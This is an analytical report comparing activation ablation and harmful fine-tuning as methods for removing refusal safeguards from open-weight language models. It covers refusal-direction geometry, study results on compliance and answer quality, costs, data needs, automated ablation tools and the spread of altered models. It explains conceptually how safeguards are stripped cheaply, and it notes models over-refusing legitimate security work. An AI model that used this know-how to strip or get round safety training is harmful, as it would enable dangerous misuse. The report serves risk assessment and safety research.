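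*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse fairly often and that refusal directions from chat models carry over to them. Qi and colleagues similarly found that a base model will continue a refusal when given its opening words. These findings may help explain why such a small edit is enough to remove refusal. If safety training mostly strengthens an existing connection, the edit only has to break that connection.

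### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction after its effect, without claiming to know what it represents. They point out that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal, in which case an ablated model would comply because it no longer represented the request as harmful.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations just before the reply begins, using three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations mostly resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, and those for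 other accepted requests just before the reply.

The researchers derived one direction from each point. The two directions had little in common. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2 than in Llama 3.

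To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should also have produced "Certainly". For harmful requests, subtracting the refusal direction also failed to change the answer to "No". An ablated model therefore probably still represents a request as harmful, but this no longer leads to a refusal.

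Harmful fine-tuning also seems to leave that signal in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples, and the models then accepted harmful requests that were not in the training data. The harmfulness signal hardly changed, and the researchers report a similar result for the refusal signal. If that holds generally, fine-tuning doesn't usually work by deleting the refusal direction, though a LoRA add-on could delete it. Fine-tuning may instead change how later parts of the model use the signal.

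### Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues subtracted one average from another, which always gives a single vector, so their method could not have shown whether other directions also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions with an optimisation procedure. They counted a direction if adding it caused refusals and deleting it stopped them without disturbing the answers to harmless requests.

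The researchers found whole cone-shaped regions of suitable directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A two-dimensional cone contains every direction of the form λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are fixed perpendicular directions and λ₁ and λ₂ are non-negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The higher-dimensional cones contained more directions that worked poorly, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

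Refusal directions at right angles to each other could still be parts of one mechanism. Deleting one direction from an activation leaves its component along the other unchanged, but the next layer computes its output from the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting one refusal direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that deleting either direction not change how strongly the other is present in the activations at any layer they check. Several directions met this condition and still affected refusal far more than random directions did, although each additional direction they found had a smaller effect.

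This conflicts more with the word "single" in the 2024 paper's title than with its experiments. Deleting one direction can stop refusals even if refusal has several separate parts, as long as it needs them all, just as a lamp goes out if someone removes the bulb or cuts the cord. Some parts may instead be backups. Joad and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found refusal features that stay inactive until something suppresses other features.

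Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of requests that a model may refuse, including hate speech, professional advice, questions too vague to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

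Yet the 11 directions had almost the same effect when the researchers added them to a model's activations. Each one increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, so in practice they worked like one control. The style of the refusal varied by direction. One led the model to stress that it isn't human, another to say it didn't understand, and others to object on moral or legal grounds. The researchers then broke the activations down into smaller features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with features specific to a style or subject.

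Their results for deletion are harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, deleting the main safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the refusals of vague or impossible requests. In one of its tables, however, deleting that direction reversed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals in a combined pool of test prompts, depending on the model. The paper doesn't fully reconcile these results, so it's unclear how far deleting a direction from one category affects refusals in the others. Joad and colleagues also don't claim to have established causation, and their three models all had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

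The number of dimensions involved in refusal may depend on what the model is refusing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counted the dimensions needed to account for 80% of the variation in a model's activations when it refuses. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests took substantially more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. A single direction therefore describes the refusals intended by safety training better than the mistaken ones.

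The concentration may come from the way developers write refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, traced the refusal direction to the adjustments that training makes at the first token of each refusal. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few phrases, so these adjustments push the activations in similar directions. When the training examples opened in more varied ways, the adjustments spread over more dimensions, and ablation removed refusals less easily. The shallow-alignment account of why fine-tuning works so quickly also centres on those opening words. Both methods may therefore exploit the same habit in refusal training, though the evidence for ablation so far comes from one very small model.

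## What did experiments that tried both methods find?

Most of the evidence on harmful fine-tuning and activation ablation comes from separate studies, which used different models, requests and ways of judging answers. Only a few experiments have applied both methods to the same models and run the same tests on the modified models. In the experiments meant to remove refusals, either method removed most of them. Their results differ on which method removes more, and two found that ablation changes a model's ordinary answers less than fine-tuning does.

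### Refusals and ordinary text in one model

Arditi and colleagues included a small comparison in the appendix of the paper that introduced ablation. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 243 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Another chat model wrote the answers, and the researchers discarded refusals and harmless answers. The fine-tuning took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. They then tested the fine-tuned model alongside the original and an ablated copy.

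Ablation had cut replies with a stock refusal phrase to 1%, and fine-tuning cut them to zero. The safety classifier rated 15% of replies safe after ablation and 8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning came out slightly ahead, but each classifier percentage is based on 100 test requests and has a standard error of about 3 or 4 points, so the 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

In a second test, ablation changed the model's ordinary behaviour less than fine-tuning did. The researchers calculated each version's average loss per token on replies that the original model had written to harmless requests. The loss was 0.195 for the original, 0.213 for the ablated model and 0.273 for the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning raised it about four times as much as ablation did. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 82%, 81% and 76% for a typical token.

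Neither method changed the loss on ordinary web pages much. On a standard collection of instructions and answers, ablation raised the loss slightly, from 1.912 to 1.944, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.626. The researchers suspect that the answers in their fine-tuning data resembled the ones in that collection. A lower loss on this one kind of text doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the model.

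The comparison is limited to one model and one fine-tuning run, by researchers whose main interest was ablation. They chose the refusal direction partly because deleting it barely changed replies to harmless requests, and they describe no similar criterion for the fine-tuning. Some of ablation's advantage on ordinary text therefore comes from how they chose the direction. They ran standard benchmarks on the ablated models but reported none for the fine-tuned one.

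### Time and computing cost

Volkov removed Llama 3's refusals cheaply by fine-tuning and also evaluated ablation. The study gives no separate cost for ablation, but Volkov judged it cheaper than even the cheapest fine-tuning method in the study because it needs no training. That fine-tuning method trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

The published figures for time and cost, though, are higher for ablation than for fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of ablating a 70-billion-weight model at less than $5, and choosing the direction took about an hour for their largest model, which has 72 billion weights. Volkov reported fine-tuning a model of about the same size in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Volkov was trying to make fine-tuning as fast as possible and the ablation researchers weren't aiming for speed. Computing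 costs only a few dollars with either method, so it hardly distinguishes them.

The two methods differ more clearly in the data they need. Ablation needs harmful requests but no harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues note that their ten-minute training run was easy, but putting together a good set of harmful answers took real effort. Volkov's prices leave out the cost of the training examples, which came from earlier projects at the same organisation.

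Volkov also found that both methods left scores on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks almost unchanged. Models altered by either method answered harmful requests about as often as models did under the best jailbreaks on the same benchmark. But the researchers who invented ablation supplied the ablated models for this test, so any difference between the methods could reflect who prepared the models. Volkov planned to repeat the ablation independently and to compare the quality of the answers, which this version of the study didn't measure.

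### Compliance and answer quality in nine models

Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, made a much broader comparison. They applied both methods to five Llama 3 models and four Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. For fine-tuning, they used the same 51 harmful examples on every model. The dangerous requests in their test were about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote these requests, and a classifier removed any it labelled safe.

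Ablation produced a higher compliance rate than fine-tuning in all nine models and all three subjects. For biological weapons, the gap was widest in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where the ablated model complied with 98% of the requests and the fine-tuned one with 73%. It was narrowest in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 99% and 98%. The paper's text gives 95% as the highest compliance rate after safeguard removal, but its tables show 98% or more for biological weapons in six of the nine ablated models.

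The unmodified models also varied more than the researchers' summary suggests. Most of the Llama models did comply with fewer than 5% of the biology requests, but the two with 70 billion weights complied with 18% and 39%. Every Qwen model complied with at least 20%, and the two smallest with about 75%. Removing safeguards has less effect on a model that already refuses few requests. Harmful fine-tuning raised compliance in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights only from 75% to 79%.

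To check whether the altered models still gave good answers, the researchers asked each one 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the replies. The 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 93% before any change, 92% after ablation and 70% after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers reported that fine-tuned Llama models typically lost 10 to 30 percentage points. The three larger Qwen models lost 5 to 8 points after fine-tuning. No ablated model lost more than 5 points, and most lost 1 or none.

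Scores on the multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed after either method, so the test showed none of this. A model can write noticeably worse answers and still pick the right option from a list of four.

These results favour ablation on both counts, but the fine-tuning could probably have gone better. In the few training answers that the paper prints as examples, the assistant agrees to help and then mostly asks the user for more details. A model that picked up this habit would give vaguer replies to both dangerous requests and trivia questions, which might have lowered both scores. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

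They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama model on 1,000 harmless examples. This raised its compliance with biology requests to 86%, compared with 73% after training on the 51 harmful ones, even though many of the harmless examples showed the assistant refusing. Fine-tuning can therefore raise this model's compliance above 73%, and Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had already reached over 99% on a larger Llama model with a larger set of harmful examples. Training on the harmless examples also lowered the model's score on the trivia questions by 12 points, which suggests that the loss of quality came from training briefly on a narrow set of answers and had little to do with whether the examples were harmful.

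The nine models also exclude two on which ablation failed. For the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, the researchers found no direction that met their conditions. They also couldn't make a good ablated version of the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion weights, because their ablation software didn't support the compressed copy that fitted on their hardware. They could fine-tune that copy, and its compliance with biology requests rose from 3% to 80%, while its trivia score fell by only 5 points. But fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered the smallest Qwen model's compliance with biology requests from 74% to 51%.

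### Accuracy times compliance

A model is of most use to someone planning an attack if it both knows the answer and is willing to give it. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two by multiplying a model's accuracy on the multiple-choice knowledge test by its compliance rate on dangerous requests:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Suppose a model answers 85% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Its score is 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. If someone removes its safeguards and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, though the model has learned nothing new. The researchers call the difference, here about 0.77, the safety gap.

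The gap grows with model size. Among the fine-tuned Llama models, it was about 0.32 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.65 for the 405-billion-weight model. The unmodified versions of both scored below 0.03, so a developer who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no difference between them. This is the researchers' main argument for testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

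The measure adds little to the compliance rate when comparing the two methods, because neither changes accuracy much. The 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.73 after ablation (0.74 accuracy × 0.98 compliance) and 0.53 after harmful fine-tuning (0.73 accuracy × 0.73 compliance), with nearly all of the difference coming from compliance.

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as well as it answers the harmless ones in the knowledge test. The researchers acknowledge that if it does worse on the dangerous ones, their measure overestimates the danger. Guessing can also inflate the score. A model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would get 25% right, so if it never refused, it would score 0.25. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which knows a great deal but usually refuses, scores only 0.15. The measure therefore works better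 for comparing versions of one model than for comparing a weak model with a strong one.

### Security tasks

Models sometimes refuse to help with defensive security work because it sounds like an attack, so removing refusals could also have a legitimate use. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested whether changing a model makes it better at such work. They gave three small Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion weights) 30 authorised security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, along with 20 general tasks and 10 requests for help with misuse.

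One study compared three main approaches: a prompt explaining that the work was authorised, ablation while the model runs, and LoRA training on 240 examples of authorised security tasks. The prompt barely changed the average score on the security tasks, which went from 0.46 to 0.47. Ablation raised it to 0.50 and LoRA to 0.87.

LoRA fine-tuning clearly scored higher, but removing refusals can account for less than half of its gain. The unmodified models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so even if every refusal had become a perfect answer, the average score would have risen from 0.46 to 0.63 at most. The rest of the gain must have come from learning how to do the tasks, or how to write answers that score well under the automatic scoring rules. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, one of the models passed one task before the training and two after it.

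The training data contained no harmful answers, so this wasn't harmful fine-tuning. The LoRA models' results reflect this: they answered 13% of misuse requests, compared with 10% for the unmodified models and 47% for the ablated models. In one control, deleting a random direction left the figure at 10%, so the ablation increase seems specific to the refusal direction. In another, LoRA training on general examples with no security content raised the figure to 30%, which fits the earlier finding that harmless data can weaken refusal.

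However, ten misuse requests and three models gave only 30 replies for each approach, so the rise from 10% to 47% is a rise from 3 replies to 14. In a smaller pilot test, ablation lowered the 1.5-billion-weight model's security score from 0.60 to 0.50, but in the main test it raised the score from 0.53 to 0.59. Differences of this size are probably noise. Deleting four directions at once left the rate on misuse requests at 10%, which is hard to explain if each of them contributes to refusal. Isaac and Gervais tested only temporary ablation, apparently at a single layer, and not the permanent edit to the weights.

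*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also tried both methods, on versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with added protections, so its results are mainly about how well those protections hold up.

The table brings together the results of the four comparisons. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest model.

| Study | Models | What the researchers measured | Unmodified | Ablated | Fine-tuned |
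|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Replies with a stock refusal phrase | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Replies that a classifier rated safe | 97% | 15% | 8% |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Loss on the original model's own text | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.273 |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Ordinary benchmark scores | Baseline | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
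| Dombrowski and colleagues | Five Llama 3 models | Compliance, biological weapons | 0–39% | 67–100% | 58–81% |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Four Qwen 2.5 models | Compliance, biological weapons | 20–75% | 92–100% | 79–98% |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Five Llama 3 models | Quality of trivia answers | 80–97% | 81–98% | 58–85% |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Four Qwen 2.5 models | Quality of trivia answers | 87–97% | 82–97% | 69–89% |
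| Isaac and Gervais | Three small Qwen 2.5 models | Score on authorised security tasks | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.87 (no harmful examples) |
| Isaac and Gervais | Three small Qwen 2.5 models | Misuse requests answered | 10% | 47% | 13% (no harmful examples) |

### Answering is not the same as helping

A reply can avoid refusing and still be useless to someone who wants to cause harm. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, an ablated Gemma model answered a request for weapon instructions with a reply laid out like real instructions, but the classifier rated the content harmless. Counting refusal phrases would record this reply as a success for the attacker.

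Counting refusal phrases can also record a refusal when the model actually helped. An ablated Qwen model began one reply with a stock refusal, then gave a general outline of what the user had asked for. Because of such errors, the researchers reported two scores for every model.

A model that has lost much of its ability can also look more dangerous than it is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against several kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, and tried many versions of each attack. When the researchers selected only for the most harmful-looking answers, one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Its answers still scored as highly harmful, but it would be a poor assistant for any purpose. The researchers therefore counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original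 score on that test.

A model can also seem safe because it lacks ability. Hossain and colleagues found that the base version of one Mistral model gave less harmful answers than the chat version, with average scores of 0.31 and 0.64 out of 1. After reading the replies, they put this down mainly to the base model's poor grasp of instructions.

Ablation and fine-tuning can fail in different ways. An ablated model mostly keeps the original's way of answering, while a fine-tuned one also learns from its new examples, which may be better or worse than the answers it would otherwise have written. Checking only for refusals doesn't detect this difference. Volkov similarly warns that a high attack success rate measures attempts to answer, and that the answers may be gibberish.

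### How the choice of judge changes the ranking

Suppose one altered model refuses 1 of 100 dangerous requests and gives useful help with 60, while another refuses 10 and gives useful help with 80. The first model would rank as more dangerous if the judge looks for refusals, and the second would if the judge looks for useful help.

Experiments that tried both methods got different results. When Arditi and colleagues counted stock refusal phrases, the two methods were nearly tied, but fine-tuning came out 7 points ahead when they used a safety classifier. Dombrowski and colleagues used a different automated judge, StrongREJECT, and found ablation ahead by 25 points on biology requests in a model of the same size from a slightly later Llama release. Because the judges differed, the two sets of figures can't simply be combined to show which method works better. The studies also used different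 requests and different fine-tuning data.

The ranking can even reverse within a single study. Isaac and Gervais found that fine-tuning did far better than ablation on useful security work, while ablation led to far more answers to misuse requests. Which result matters more depends on whether the reader wants a capable assistant for defensive work or wants to know which change is more dangerous.

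Automated judges use different criteria. Llama Guard 2, the classifier that Arditi and colleagues used, labels whether a reply contains unsafe content. StrongREJECT scores whether a reply complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is. An answer that is harmful in tone but short on detail could therefore count as unsafe under Llama Guard 2 but get a low StrongREJECT score. Volkov counted 11 ways of measuring successful attacks in earlier work. Some researchers read the answers themselves, others searched for set phrases, and others used a classifier or a GPT model.

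To see how far such tests agree, Hossain and colleagues compared how much tampering raised scores on StrongREJECT and on three other safety benchmarks. The correlations with StrongREJECT were 0.54, 0.66 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The tests measure something in common, so the broad finding that both methods remove most refusals doesn't depend on any one of them. But the correlations are low enough that two methods with similar results could easily rank in the opposite order on a different test.

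The quality judgement behind StrongREJECT also has a limit that affects all of these studies. A language model acting as judge may not notice when a specific, convincing answer is wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues say a direct test would need realistic dangerous questions and expert answers to compare with the model's replies. They knew of no such benchmark, and they warn that publishing one could itself be a serious security risk.

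## How do the two compare in money, data and skill?

Removing a model's safeguards takes computing time, hardware with enough memory, data, some skill and a way to check that the result works. Computing costs so little that it makes almost no difference to the choice between activation ablation and harmful fine-tuning. Ablation's main advantage is that it needs no examples of harmful answers, though these have become easier to get. Both methods cost almost nothing for people who download a model that somebody else has altered.

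| What a removal takes | Activation ablation | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running the model on a few hundred requests | Training, often for minutes or hours |
| Memory | About as much as running the model | Somewhat more with LoRA, several times more with full fine-tuning |
| Data | Harmful and harmless requests | Usually harmful requests with compliant answers |
| Know-how | Software adapted to the model's design | Standard training software and some trial and error |
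| Checking | Partly built into the method | A separate step |

### Computing and memory

Arditi and colleagues estimate that ablating a 70-billion-weight model costs under $5 in computing, because the work is mostly running the model on short requests. They used 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests to find candidate refusal directions and choose among them. They could compare the candidates without generating whole replies, because a model's first word usually shows whether it is going to refuse.

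Fine-tuning takes more computation per word than ablation because it requires running the model and then working backwards through it to calculate the adjustments. Still, Volkov's fine-tuning cost less than the ablation of a model of about the same size, and both sums are too small to affect most people's choice of method.

Memory is a bigger constraint. Models usually store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and a high-end graphics processor may hold only 80. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. People can also store weights less precisely, and at half a byte per weight the larger model shrinks to 35 gigabytes.

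Ablation needs little more memory than running the model, so hardware that can run a model uncompressed can usually ablate it too. LoRA needs somewhat more memory, but the difference would stop few people who can already run the model.

### Data

Both methods need harmful requests, which are easy to find because researchers publish large sets of them to test whether models refuse. Fine-tuning, unlike ablation, usually also needs compliant answers, and a good set of those takes effort to prepare.

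Fine-tuning needs compliant answers to train on, but getting them has become less of an obstacle since the first studies. It needs few of them, and there are now thousands of models that seldom refuse and can write them. Some sets of requests with compliant answers are public, and people can reuse a set on one model after another, as Dombrowski and colleagues did.

The examples don't always have to be harmful. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples substantially weakened the safety training of 16 models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI.

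Even in 2023, the answers were not always the expensive part. For Zhan and colleagues, the requests cost more, and ablation needs those too.

Ablation still has one advantage over fine-tuning on data of uncertain quality, because it gives the model no new answers to imitate. A fine-tuned model learns from whatever is in its examples, including vagueness and mistakes, so somebody has to judge whether the answers are good. That is hard for a person who wants the model's help because they don't know the subject.

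Fine-tuning is the better choice for teaching a model a skill, as in the security tests of Isaac and Gervais. Some cybersecurity firms prefer fine-tuning existing models to using ones with their safeguards removed, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article.

### Know-how

Fine-tuning is routine in the AI industry, and standard software for it works on most open-weight models. Ablation came out of research on model internals, and the software has to be adapted to each model's design. For example, the toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues can fine-tune any model it supports without further set-up, but before ablating a model, the user has to specify every part of it that adds to the residual stream.

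Fine-tuning can be difficult too, because small changes in the training settings can greatly change the result. The toolkit therefore includes an automatic search for good settings. When researchers first published ablation, it was not obviously the easier method for someone starting from nothing. They did not have to prepare answers, but they had to know more about the model.

Automated tools have since removed most of that work. Once one programmer has adapted the software to a model's design, everyone else can use it without understanding how it works. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a free ablation tool that needs only two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

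Journalists at the Financial Times used the same tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their article, republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. This is good evidence that the tool takes little skill to use, but weaker evidence about hardware, because the article doesn't specify what computer the journalists used. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, which would not fit in an ordinary computer's memory without compression.

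Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior employee at a leading AI lab, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. His company tests AI models for developers, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. A laptop at that price could also hold only a small or heavily compressed model. But Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, also told the Financial Times that removing safeguards might once have taken a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average one.

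People can automate harmful fine-tuning as well as ablation. Dombrowski and colleagues put both in one toolkit, and a simple tool for harmful fine-tuning could include the training examples. Ablation is therefore convenient today partly because of the method itself and partly because somebody built an easy tool for it.

### Checking the result

With either method, someone has to confirm that the altered model answers harmful requests and otherwise still works. Ablation includes some of this testing, because choosing the direction involves checking its effect on harmless requests.

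Fine-tuning has no such step built in, and multiple-choice tests can miss the damage it does. A careful person can check the model's written answers, choose better examples and retrain it, but each attempt takes time.

None of these checks shows whether an answer about a dangerous subject is correct. With either ablation or fine-tuning, a novice can see that the model has stopped refusing but can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. An expert who could tell the difference needs the model less.

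The people who publish altered models don't always achieve what researchers do. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Sokhansanj (2025) tested a selection of altered models from Hugging Face on requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulation. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. Several research teams have reported compliance above 95% on their own tests. Size made little difference in Sokhansanj's tests, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models with 70 billion. These figures cover altered models in general, so they don't show which method works better in practice.

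### What changes with size

Very large models are harder to alter, mainly because they need so much memory. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in total. At two bytes per weight, that holds at most 320 billion weights, and the researchers put their practical limit at about 300 billion. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, so it needs 810 gigabytes.

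A compressed copy with one byte per weight needs only 405 gigabytes, so the researchers could fine-tune this model, but they could not ablate it. LoRA suits compressed models because it leaves the stored weights unchanged, while permanent ablation has to rewrite them. This was a limit of the software in 2025 and probably not of the method. The researchers expected that, with proper support for compressed models, their toolkit could handle models with more than a trillion weights.

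By 2026, researchers had fine-tuned a model of about that size, Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A group that included researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Brown University spent less than $500 on computing to remove its safeguards, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* (2026). Another summary of their evaluation, *Kimi K2.5*, adds that one person did this in about ten hours, that refusals fell from 100% to 5%, and that the model kept its core capabilities. Both accounts of the April 2026 evaluation are second-hand.

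There seems to be no comparable public figure for ablation at this scale. The closest is a claim reported in Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). The Palo Alto startup Abliteration says it ablated GLM-5.3, Z.AI's recent open-weight model, and that the model's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged". If so, someone has solved the software problem for at least one recent large model. The claim about quality comes from the company itself, which is using it to sell its product.

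For models this large, running the model soon costs more than removing its safeguards. Suppose renting one graphics processor costs $3 an hour and the model needs eight. Running it then costs $24 an hour, so a $500 removal costs less than 21 hours of use. If a compressed 70-billion-weight model runs on one such processor, a $5 removal costs as much as 100 minutes of use.

Newer models may need even more hardware. The weights of Moonshot's later Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast, so just holding them would take 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who can pay for that can also pay for either kind of removal. Size therefore protects a model mostly by limiting who can run it at all, whether or not its safeguards have been removed.

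### How sharing reduces the cost

So far the comparison has assumed that everyone removes the safeguards themselves. Most users don't need to, because an altered model is a file that one person can make and any number of people can copy. If making it costs F, N people download it, and each pays c to run it, the average cost per person is:

cost per person = F/N + c

Suppose that one person ablates a model with $5 of computing and four hours of work, and another fine-tunes the same model with $50 of computing and twenty hours of work, including the time to prepare answers. If their time is worth $50 an hour, ablation costs $205 and fine-tuning costs $1,050. (These figures are invented, and they deliberately make fine-tuning look expensive.)

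| People who download the model | Ablation, cost per person | Fine-tuning, cost per person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $205.00 | $1,050.00 | $845.00 |
| 100 | $2.05 | $10.50 | $8.45 |
| 10,000 | $0.02 | $0.11 | $0.08 |

Ablation saves $845 over fine-tuning if one person uses the model, but only about eight cents each if 10,000 people split the cost. People who download these models usually pay nothing, because the makers mostly give them away. The cost of running the model, c, is the same with either method because neither needs to make the model noticeably larger.

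Similarly, only the maker of an altered model needs the skill to remove its safeguards. More than half of the altered models that Sokhansanj identified came in a file format designed for home computers, so the makers, or others who repackaged their work, had already done much of the preparation.

Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads. A small number of skilled people can therefore supply most users, so the average person's ability to remove safeguards matters less than it first seems.

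Ablation's lower cost still matters when few people would share the expense of altering a model, as with an obscure model that nobody else has altered or a private one that a company has trained for its own use. It also matters just after a release, before altered copies appear. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told the Financial Times, which tested the ablation tool he created, that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A cheap, automated method would probably produce altered versions of more models, and sooner, even if it hardly changed what each version cost its users.

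### Hosted services

A person who downloads an altered model still needs a computer that can run it. Hosted services run the model for their customers, who need neither the weights nor the hardware. In September 2026, Abliteration began offering its altered version of GLM-5.3 through a web page and an API. The company says the service is for testing security systems and AI agents, and one of its founders argues that defenders have to be able to reproduce what attackers do.

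Hosting also restores some control over how people use the model, though the company decides how much. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media reports that the company lets customers add their own restrictions and is working on preventing violence, but has not yet set up robust identity checks.

A company could host a fine-tuned model the same way. Customers would use the same kind of page, and most would have no reason to care how the company had removed the refusals.

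### How many altered models are there?

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research showing that ablated models on the site now outnumber those altered by other methods. The research was by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

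The figures fit the most obvious explanation, which is that ablation has become the easiest method for the people who make these models. But a count of models is a poor measure of how many people use each method, because someone with an automated tool can produce dozens of models in the time that a careful fine-tuning project takes. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025. If he is right, that one tool could account for a large part of the total.

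The counts also depend on how people label their models. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words associated with removing safeguards and found 8,608 repositories (the pages from which people download models) in 2025, more than NPR's figure for the following year. But the search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean anyone removed a safeguard. Such a search also misses models that people altered without saying so, including those that lost some of their refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning. And if several people convert the same altered model into different file formats, it appears several times.

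*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article in Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026), reports more than 6,500 models for July 2026. That figure includes models tagged "uncensored" as well as ablated ones, so the difference from NPR's figure doesn't necessarily show growth between May and July.

Downloads are a better measure of demand, though not of how many people use these models. Weidmann says that people have downloaded models made with his tool 13 million times, or about 3,700 times for each of the 3,500 models. In the example above, that many downloads would bring the cost per person to about 6 cents for ablation and 28 cents for fine-tuning. Downloads are probably uneven, with a few very popular models and many that hardly anyone wanted.

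Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and that someone who runs a model on a series of rented machines may download it again each time. A hosted service, by contrast, might download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

Download counts also don't show what people do with the models. NPR found accounts of people using them for pornography and of someone in an extremist chat room who claimed to have asked one about explosives, but it calls this evidence anecdotal. Others use them for security testing or because they are annoyed by models that refuse too much. The 13 million downloads could include a great deal of misuse or very little, and whether ablation has increased misuse is a separate question.

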